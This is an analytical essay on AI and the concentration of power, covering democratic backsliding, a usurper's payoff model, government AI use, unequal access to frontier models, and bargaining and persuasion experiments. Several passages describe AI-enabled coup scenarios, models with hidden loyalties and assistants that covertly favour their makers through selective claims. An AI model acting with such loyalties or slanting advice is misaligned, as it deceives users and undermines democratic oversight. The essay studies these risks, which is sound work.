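In the United States, many of the changes have affected the civil service. According to Nord and colleagues, the Trump administration removed senior officials it considered disloyal from the Defense and Justice Departments and the FBI. It also dismissed inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse, from at least 17 agencies. The Supreme Court has since struck down the rules that protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the president dismissed the last three members of the Election Assistance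 Commission, which certifies voting systems. He can't dismiss the officials who run elections, because they work for states and counties.

### What each lost check is worth to a usurper

Losing a check on power can make a power grab more likely to succeed, or make failure less harmful to whoever attempts it. Suppose a president wants to stay in office after losing an election. He needs the courts, the election commission and the police to go along, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, his chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If he controls one of them, the chance that it goes along rises to 90%, and his chance of success rises to 22.5%.

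Suppose also that he gains 1 if he succeeds. If he fails, he loses 1 in standing, and another 6 if he goes to prison. Independent courts would convict him half the time, so his average loss from failing is 4. Captured courts would convict him one time in ten, which reduces the average loss to 1.6. As in the earlier model, he acts if his chance of success is above L / (G + L), where G is his gain of 1 and L is his average loss of 4 or 1.6, depending on the courts.

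| Bodies he controls | Chance of success | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 80% |
| Courts | 22.5% | 62% |
| Courts and election commission | 40.5% | 62% |
| Courts, election commission and police | 72.9% | 62% |

The leader waits until he controls all three bodies before he attempts a power grab. Each capture raises his chance of success by more than the one before, so the first, of the courts, looks the least dangerous. But it also lowers the chance of success he needs before he will act. If he still expected independent courts to punish him, a 73% chance wouldn't be enough. The example leaves out how the bodies react to each other. When one gives in, the others may follow, or they may become alarmed and resist harder.

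A failed coup plotter now has reason to expect prison in Brazil, but might hope for a pardon in the United States if his side ends up in office. Brazilian courts convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Donald Trump, on the first day of his second term, pardoned about 1,500 people over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Nord and colleagues think these pardons may amount to a tacit endorsement of future violence.

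Before attempting a power grab, a leader can also weaken another check, soldiers' readiness to refuse unlawful orders. Trump accused Democratic lawmakers of sedition for saying that the military should refuse such orders. In Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, 93% of the experts surveyed considered his accusation a threat to democracy.

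Backsliding can also make a power grab unnecessary. A president who already controls the courts and can expect to win every election gains little from a coup, so G shrinks along with L. Bukele never needed to send in the army to stay in office. The most dangerous time may therefore be when a leader has weakened the checks on their power enough to escape punishment but could still lose the next election.

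AI would make some of these checks matter more. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first, with only minimal review of whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let him go ahead. With no officials left to refuse his orders, the courts' decision may be the last chance to stop him.

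### How far democracy has declined

By V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. The size of the global decline depends on how they average countries' scores. If every country counts equally, the average is back to its 1995 level and 10% below its peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level and 30% below its peak, largely because of declines in very large countries such as India.

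The decline in the United States matters most for AI because most frontier developers are based there. The four best-known measures all show a decline, but its size differs between them. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) reports the first three, which compare 2025 with 2024. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports the last, which compares July 2026 with November 2024.

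| Measure of American democracy | Scale | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem liberal democracy index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 0 to 100 | 67 | 60 | 10% |

V-Dem's index probably fell furthest partly because it gives heavy weight to checks on the executive. Its score for how well Congress restrains the president dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, the lowest in more than a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do as much damage to democracy in Hungary, and Narendra Modi about a decade in India.

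V-Dem's experts rescore elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 index uses the 2024 scores for the fairness of American elections. The fall in the index could otherwise have been even larger. The first scores to reflect the November 2026 midterms will come in 2027. The Democrats' victories in Texas are at least evidence that the opposition can still win.

The experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch have become a little less worried about US democracy. Their average rating fell to 53 in April 2025 but recovered to 60 by July 2026, close to their ratings of Poland and Mexico. About 55% said the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41% said that elections were unfair and the checks weak. Bright Line Watch surveyed 492 political scientists again in October, and describes the trend since late 2025 as a partial rebound. Other assessments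 are more negative. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) for July to October rates one of eight areas as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

All of these scores rely heavily on experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked for decline using measures that didn't depend on it, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. They found little evidence that the world as a whole had become less democratic over the previous decade. Ruling parties were still losing elections about as often as before. Little and Meng suggest that experts may have started to score countries more harshly, perhaps because they keep hearing that democracy is in trouble.

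Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argue that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and often require judgement too. A leader who controls most television stations may still lose an election, so counting defeats would miss much of what he had done. They also found little sign in V-Dem's data that its experts had become biased in the way Little and Meng suspected.

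V-Dem's latest figures give some support to both sides. The most widespread decline is in freedom of expression, which is harder to judge objectively than whether a president has respected a term limit. But the experts do raise scores when they see improvement, as they did sharply for Mauritius and Poland after the opposition won elections there. They would be less likely to do that if they were gloomy about democracy in general. Experts' forecasts deserve more suspicion than their ratings of the present, and Bright Line Watch adjusts some forecasts because earlier ones were too pessimistic.

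Little and Meng's finding is about the global average, so it is compatible with severe backsliding in particular countries. The risk of a power grab using AI depends much more on what happens in the United States and China than on the average. Some of the American evidence doesn't rely on expert ratings. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. Executive orders can be legal, so the count doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, but it fits the experts' view that power has moved from Congress to the president.

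### How often democracies fall

Coups were common in the second half of the twentieth century. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) records 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Soldiers have since taken power in Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Niger, among other countries.

Very few of these coups overthrew a mature democracy. Chile and Uruguay, both in 1973, are among the exceptions. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is now many times richer than that. But the plotters of these coups needed soldiers, so the record would be a poor guide to the risk from an army of robots.

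Backsliding ends in dictatorship more often than commonly thought, at least once it has gone a long way. *How Democracies Prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) counted 59 episodes of sustained and substantial decline since 1993 and found that 36 democracies had broken down. 80,000 Hours calls this outcome rare, but the two claims conflict less than they seem to, because most democracies never enter such an episode and smaller declines don't count as one.

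Nord and colleagues report a breakdown rate of about 70% for countries that began to lose democracy soon after gaining it. This figure is of limited use because it covers only declines that are still under way, leaving out countries that have recovered. All 14 democracies in the group had also become more democratic only recently, so they are poor comparisons for the United States.

V-Dem's definition of autocracy is also much broader than most people's idea of a dictatorship. It includes countries whose multiparty elections aren't free and fair. Hungary was classed as an autocracy at the end of 2025, yet its voters removed Orbán a few months later. So a democracy can break down by V-Dem's definition and still be a long way from extreme power concentration.

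Recovery is often fragile, however. Seema Shah, of the intergovernmental body International IDEA, says in WYSO's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026) that 90% of democracies that recover from a decline suffer another within five years. Allies of the old government often stay in important posts, and a new government may be unable to remove them without itself breaking the law. In Poland, voters replaced the Law and Justice party's government in 2023, but the country's democracy score is still below its 2015 level. A new government would find it even harder to remove the old leader's influence if he had also put AI loyal to him into government.

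### Job losses, upheaval and partisan voters

Economic trouble has often helped the opponents of democracy, which matters because AI might put many people out of work. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies. After a financial crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar effect after ordinary recessions.

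In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that the Great Depression helped fascist parties most where the slump lasted longest, democracy was new and such parties already had a foothold. This suggests that the same wave of layoffs would be more dangerous in a country where backsliding had already begun.

Economic conditions also affect the risk of a coup. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), John Londregan and Keith Poole studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. They estimated that a coup was 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. They also found that slow growth raised the risk and that one coup made another more likely.

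AI differs from this history because it could put people out of work while the economy was growing quickly, rather than during a slump. Fast growth should make a coup less likely, and would give the government more money to support the unemployed. But workers who lost their jobs during a boom might be angrier than those who lost them in a slump that hurt everyone. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. This suggests that automation can change how people vote even when the economy is growing, though a vote for a particular candidate isn't necessarily a vote against democracy.

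Voters who dislike a leader's attacks on democracy may still vote for him if they prefer his policies. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose parties and policies varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party.

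Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12% of their vote share on average. That would be enough to lose many close races, but much of the loss came from voters who had little reason to prefer them anyway. In realistic contests, where the candidates came from different parties and disagreed on policy, Graham and Svolik estimate that only 3.5% of voters would change their vote to punish a violation of democratic principles. Voters were less willing to do so when they and the candidates were more polarised.

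The experiment may understate how voters would react to an obvious power grab, because an invented candidate is easier to forgive than a real one who has just cancelled an election. It is more relevant to the small steps that come first. The public can also turn against such steps. Bright Line Watch asked Americans about redrawing electoral districts outside the usual ten-year cycle to benefit one party. Republicans were the most supportive, but their support fell from 52% in September 2025 to 34% in July 2026.

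### How governments already use AI

Governments already use AI for some of the work that once limited how many people they could watch. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, a commentary from Georgetown University, says authorities have used facial-recognition tools such as Clearview AI and Mobile Fortify to identify and punish protesters. Palantir's software can combine government records with data bought from companies. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas and cancel the visas of those it identified.

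AI can also help a leader watch his own officials. Reuters reported in April 2025 that some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was using AI to search staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI in this way to make decisions about staff. If the managers were right, officials might stop objecting to orders long before AI could do their jobs.

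There is much less evidence that AI has replaced officials on a large scale. More than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025, but mainly through layoffs and voluntary departures, many of which DOGE initiated. ProPublica found one case in which AI took over a judgement officials would normally make. DOGE used AI to pick contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and the AI wrongly valued some small contracts at $34 million. For now, a government can get rid of officials who might refuse an order even if AI can't replace them, but it also loses their work.

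A major dispute over what governments may do with AI began when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. The company wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order in April.

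The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. That is reasonable, since nobody voted for Anthropic's managers. But "any lawful use" offers little protection if Congress has not kept the law up to date. American agencies can already buy location data that they might otherwise need a warrant for, and AI makes it far easier to turn such data into a record of someone's life.

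### Safeguards, and how oversight could backfire

*AI-enabled coups* recommends using several suppliers, which protects a government against hidden loyalties but gives it more power over each company. If only one company could supply the Pentagon, its refusal would be a serious obstacle, but when there are several, officials can punish the one that refuses and buy from another. Having several suppliers would be a better safeguard against an abusive president if they all kept the same limits, or if Congress wrote those limits into law so that no company could gain business by dropping them.

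It is unclear who would enforce a ban on partisan use of government AI. The Hatch Act already restricts political activity by federal employees, but an AI system isn't an employee, so investigators would have to find the person who instructed it. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, but it leaves the executive to judge what counts as neutral. Records that a court or an opposition party could inspect would offer more protection, because they would show whether an agency had used AI mainly against one side.

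The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, would do little to restrain a president who wanted openly loyal AI systems. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. The accord might help expose a chief executive who was building hidden loyalties into AI, but it is voluntary, and its commitments apply to the companies rather than the government.

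80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. An official who can inspect every frontier model learns which ones would be most useful for seizing power. If he can also delay a model's release, he can press its developer for favours without making an explicit threat. The danger is greater where the regulator depends on the president. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies, Congress can no longer count on being able to protect the head of a new AI regulator from dismissal.

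Dividing oversight of the companies between the branches of government makes more sense than leaving them alone, because a president could still put pressure on them through contracts, tariffs or investigations. *AI-enabled coups* recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoiding a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If Congress and the courts received the same test results as executive officials, the president would find it harder to hide what a model could do or to invent a reason for blocking it. This would still depend on Congress being willing to use the information, and V-Dem's experts found that willingness most lacking in 2025.

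The paper also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support such rules while they don't know who will benefit from breaking them. Trump cannot legally run for president again in 2028, so both American parties have some reason to worry about what the next president could do with a loyal AI workforce. A party confident of keeping the presidency would have much less reason to support the rules.

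## Is access to the strongest AI assistants becoming more unequal?

Basic AI assistants are spreading quickly, but access to the strongest ones became more unequal in 2026. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and open models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best commercial ones. But the American government and the leading developers have begun to choose who may use some new models. Some employees of those developers also think their most capable systems should never be sold.

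### Four kinds of unequal access

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three gaps: whether people can use an AI assistant at all, how good it is, and how many copies they can run. A fourth gap is delay, as some people get the same system months after others. The chapter on access in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) was an early statement of the general worry about unequal access. Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind worked on both.

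Lacking an AI assistant hurts most where the alternative is an expensive expert. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might learn from an assistant that her eviction notice is invalid, while her neighbour, who gets the same notice but has no assistant, moves out. Even if assistants are legally on sale where he lives, he may not have one because they cost too much or work badly in his language, or because he doesn't know what to ask.

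A weaker model is a bigger handicap when the other side has AI too. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, for example, the tenant's assistant has to find an argument that holds up against the reply from the landlord's assistant. Sharp and colleagues think reasoning ability and access to outside tools will matter most here. An assistant that can't search court records can still give advice, but it may miss a precedent that would have won the dispute.

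Computing power determines how many copies of an AI assistant someone can run and for how long. A company facing a lawsuit could have a thousand copies read every document and test every possible defence. If the copies are nearly identical, each extra one adds less, because they increasingly repeat each other's work. If a tenant has $100 to spend on a dispute and her landlord has $10,000, he can buy a hundred times as much AI work as she can, however far prices fall. But once $100 pays for reading everything relevant to the case, his other $9,900 may not help him much.

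Delayed access matters most for strategy and for understanding events. Suppose one party gets a much better model for planning its campaign six months before an election, and its rival gets the same model a month after the vote. If the early access helps the first party win, that party will hold office even after its rival has the same model.

### Who uses AI assistants

People in rich countries use AI assistants much more than people in poor ones. The Anthropic Economic Index report of September 2025 compared each country's use of Anthropic's model Claude with the size of its working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. The average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average one in Nigeria. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so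 the gap in overall AI use is probably smaller.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Sharp and colleagues attribute its rapid spread in poorer countries to people being able to give it instructions in ordinary language. The gap in use seems to be closing, though it could stay large for years because poorer countries started from a low level.

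AI of a given quality has also become far cheaper. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The best AI has not become cheaper in the same way. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT plan at $200 a month, ten times the price of its standard paid plan, for people who wanted its strongest models and more use of them.

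Sharp and colleagues expect this pattern to last, with nearly everyone able to use a basic assistant but large differences remaining in the most valuable uses. They also warn that people with few alternatives may come to depend on their assistants more than others do. If the service changes or stops, poor users may have nobody else to ask for the help a rich user could get from an accountant.

### New limits on the strongest models

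In June 2026, the American government began to directly influence who could use new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after unveiling them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

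The official reason was cybersecurity. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software, which would help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

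Later releases limited particular abilities instead of whole models. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Fable is as clever as Mythos but refuses some tasks that Mythos would carry out.

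This is a much narrower gap than exclusive access, at least for most political purposes, because planning a campaign doesn't require a model that can break into a power station. The June order was more worrying for equality between countries, because it cut foreigners off from the whole model. Sharp and colleagues had suggested that governments might allow only weaker versions of AI assistants to be exported, and the United States briefly went further.

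The widest gap may be between the models developers use themselves and the ones they sell. People at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. It summarises an Axios article by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which is based on more than two dozen sources. Unreleased models already do valuable work at both companies. One of OpenAI's helped to produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and an Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

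A model that can prove theorems may also be unusually good at planning, which could help a company gain political power in a way that proving theorems doesn't. Outsiders can't check whether the model has this ability.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models limit how exclusive access can become, because their developers can't take them back once people have downloaded them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, but the difference is too small to show that the gap is growing.

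Other tests suggest a longer delay. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests to measure how long open models took to match each score that a closed model had already reached. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, perhaps because their developers had trained them, deliberately or not, on material from the published tests. The analysis finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

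The private tests may make the gap between closed and open models look larger than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside companies, which sometimes run them badly. Some closed developers may also have seen some of the private questions. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay between closed and open models at six to seven months in October 2026.

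A delay in access matters more when AI is improving quickly. Researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates, a model that is d months ahead can do tasks 2^(d/4) times as long.

| Comparison | Delay | How many times as long the leader's tasks are |
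|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 4 months | 2 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months | 2.8–3.4 |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months | 4–5.7 |
| A delay of one year | 12 months | 8 |

The time a developer uses a model internally before release adds to this gap. If a developer's staff use a model for six months before it goes on sale, and open models match it four months after that, the staff are ten months ahead of anyone who relies on open models. The tasks they give their model can then be 5.7 times as long as those an open model can handle.

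These ratios don't measure political power. Someone whose assistant can do an eight-hour task doesn't have eight times the political power of someone whose assistant can do a one-hour task. A president with the best model still needs people or machines to carry out his orders, and a judge with an older model can still strike those orders down.

Even as a measure of usefulness, the ratio can be misleading, because a task often requires a minimum level of ability. If checking a contract takes an expert two hours, a model that can handle 32-hour tasks and one that can handle 64-hour tasks will probably both be good enough. But if breaking into a military network takes an expert 50 hours, a factor of two could decide who succeeds. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, stress the more encouraging case, in which weaker models are good enough. They think two recent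 Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding and other work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open models can therefore be good enough for many purposes even while they fall further behind the strongest models.

### What a stronger assistant is worth in a bargain

The best direct evidence on unequal assistants comes from bargaining. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a market for second-hand goods among 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and copies of Claude then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. In the version of the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the copies made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

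Anthropic also ran three other versions, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Telling Claude to bargain hard made no clear difference.

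The employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. Employees rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. People who don't know that their assistant is costing them money are unlikely to demand a better one, and even less likely to demand a law about unequal access.

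These were small deals between colleagues, and the company that ran the experiment sells the better model. The assistants also chose which deals to pursue, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities. But university researchers had already found a similar pattern. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with one another in simulated sales of real products, including cars, houses and electronics. The seller knew the wholesale price, the buyer had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

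Zhu and his co-authors then compared deals in which both sides used a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with the weaker model paid about 2% more, while sellers with the weaker model accepted prices 9.5% lower on average. That could be disastrous for a business with thin margins. If a dealer buys a car for $18,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000, a price 9.5% lower cuts his profit from $2,000 to $100.

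The weaker models also made serious mistakes. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with less than 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Such mistakes happened mostly when the budget was small, so they would hurt poor people most.

A better model helps in a negotiation, but patience, meaning how little a side loses by waiting, can matter more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured how buyers and suppliers split the gains from a deal. Using a more capable model shifted the split by about 17 percentage points, while differences in patience shifted it by about 35. A large company can usually wait longer than a worker whose rent is due, so giving both the same assistant would leave much of the company's advantage in place.

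Models also don't always use the advantages they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), researchers told some AI sellers what the buyer cared about most. The sellers understood the information but used it to make concessions without asking for anything in return, so only the buyers gained. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested how models bargained over the sale of a house. As the seller, GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often won all of the available gain, while GPT-4o-mini did badly even from a strong position. A model's general ability is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it bargains.

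These experiments are all about prices. Their percentages would not apply when parties form a coalition or a ministry negotiates with an AI company, because the two sides then bargain over many issues at once and can threaten each other. But the experiments show that unequal assistants can shift money from one side to the other without either side cheating. Repeated over millions of deals, this could add to economic inequality, and so to gradual concentration of power.

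### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

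The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

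AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it gave people more information. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims in each conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were wrong.

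In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This only partly counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuasion, because they were talking about getting people to act against their own interests, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's interests.

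Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before an election or keep talking to them, which gives an advantage to whoever can afford many conversations. Human canvassers would need about 233,000 hours to talk to a million voters for 14 minutes each. With AI, the main costs are computing power and getting people to reply.

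Getting voters to reply may be the harder part. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, while most voters ignore messages from strangers. Campaigns that already have large lists of supporters and phone numbers would have an advantage that no AI model can provide.

The experiments used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so they compare people who have AI with people who don't. We can learn little from them about how much a campaign would gain from a slightly better model than its opponent's. If both sides used similar AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could even help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals.

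### Assistants that favour their makers

Equal access would not protect people if their assistants all favored the same positions. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a company that decides which positions its models will argue for could influence a debate even if both sides had the same model. The company would then hold the power, and data on how many people have access would not show this.

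In a mild case from July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. If training had made Grok lean toward Musk's views instead, there would have been no such search for users to notice.

An assistant's answers could also be biased without containing any false statements. Suppose a legislator's aide asks an assistant to compare two bills on AI, one strict and one lenient, and the lenient one suits the company that made the assistant. The assistant lists eleven real problems with the strict bill and four with the lenient one. The aide could check every item and find no errors, but she might still favour the lenient bill because the number of claims matters so much in persuasion.

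A simple test for bias is to ask an assistant the same question twice with the names changed, for example by attributing the same conduct first to the assistant's maker and then to a rival. Another is to ask assistants from several companies. This should work well when the bias favours one company over another, but less well when the companies' interests agree. If every leading developer would benefit from a weaker law, their assistants might all lean towards it, and the aide could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

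Open models help here because researchers can test them as often as they like, and the developer can't alter a copy already downloaded. They can still be biased, though. A bias towards the Chinese government would be a particular concern with Chinese models, which are among the strongest open ones.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI assistants could take away much of the enormous power that online platforms have over their users. Someone whose assistant compares every shop no longer depends on the order in which one website lists its products. But she gains this independence only if the assistant works for her. If the platform provides it, she may still depend on the same company, now through its assistant.

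### Who should get access to what

Wider access to AI assistants would do less good where people use them against each other. A tenant who wants to understand her lease benefits from a decent assistant even if her landlord has a better one. If they are bargaining over the rent, the difference between the two assistants also matters. Guaranteeing everyone a basic assistant would largely solve the problem of understanding a lease, but it would only reduce the landlord's advantage in bargaining.

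Sharp and colleagues call such a guarantee "universal basic agency". A government could provide a public assistant or help people pay for private ones. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and leave people unable to switch. If most citizens got their advice from a state-run assistant, a leader could also use it to mislead them. Subsidies that people could spend on any of several assistants would be safer, although the companies would still have their own biases.

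*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another remedy, certifying assistants so that they deal only with others of similar ability. This might work in a marketplace whose owner can set the rules, but it seems less likely to work in politics or in court, where the side with the stronger assistant has no reason to agree to it.

The case against sharing everything is strongest for hacking and biological weapons, because one malicious user can do great harm and defences take time to build. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos show that a developer can at least partly separate these abilities from the rest, as the rules proposed in *AI-enabled coups* would require. Such limits may not last long. If open models reach the same hacking ability six or seven months later, keeping a model from the public mainly gives defenders that much time to fix their software.

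Limits on access also give power to whoever grants the exceptions. A government that approves customers one by one could favour companies that support it, or deny access to an opposition-led state that wants to protect its election systems. Published criteria and a right to appeal to a court would make this harder. Giving Congress and the courts access that doesn't depend on the president's approval would also help, since they may need these systems most when they disagree with him.

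Judges, legislators and journalists also need to keep some of their work secret from whoever runs the assistant. A reporter with leaked documents about an AI company would be unwise to load them into that company's assistant, and an opposition politician might have the same worry about an assistant run by the government. They could instead run an open model on their own computers, and for them the privacy may be worth using a model several months behind the best closed ones. They would still need enough computing power and someone who knows how to run the model. Public money for these would probably help watchdogs more than a subscription to the latest closed model.

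Auditors need a different kind of access from users because they have to examine a model, not just use it. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI would let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its internal systems. Depending on the work, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will assess whether some unreleased models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which is close to a test for hidden loyalties. OpenAI chose the assessors itself, which is a weakness. Access would be more reliable if the law gave independent auditors a right to it.

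The hardest case is a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Keeping it inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but it also gives the company exclusive access. It doesn't make the model safe either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios. Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under consideration, in which customers could use the strongest systems only through products for business, science and mathematics. Scientists would benefit, but a court or newspaper trying to understand what the developer was doing would gain little.

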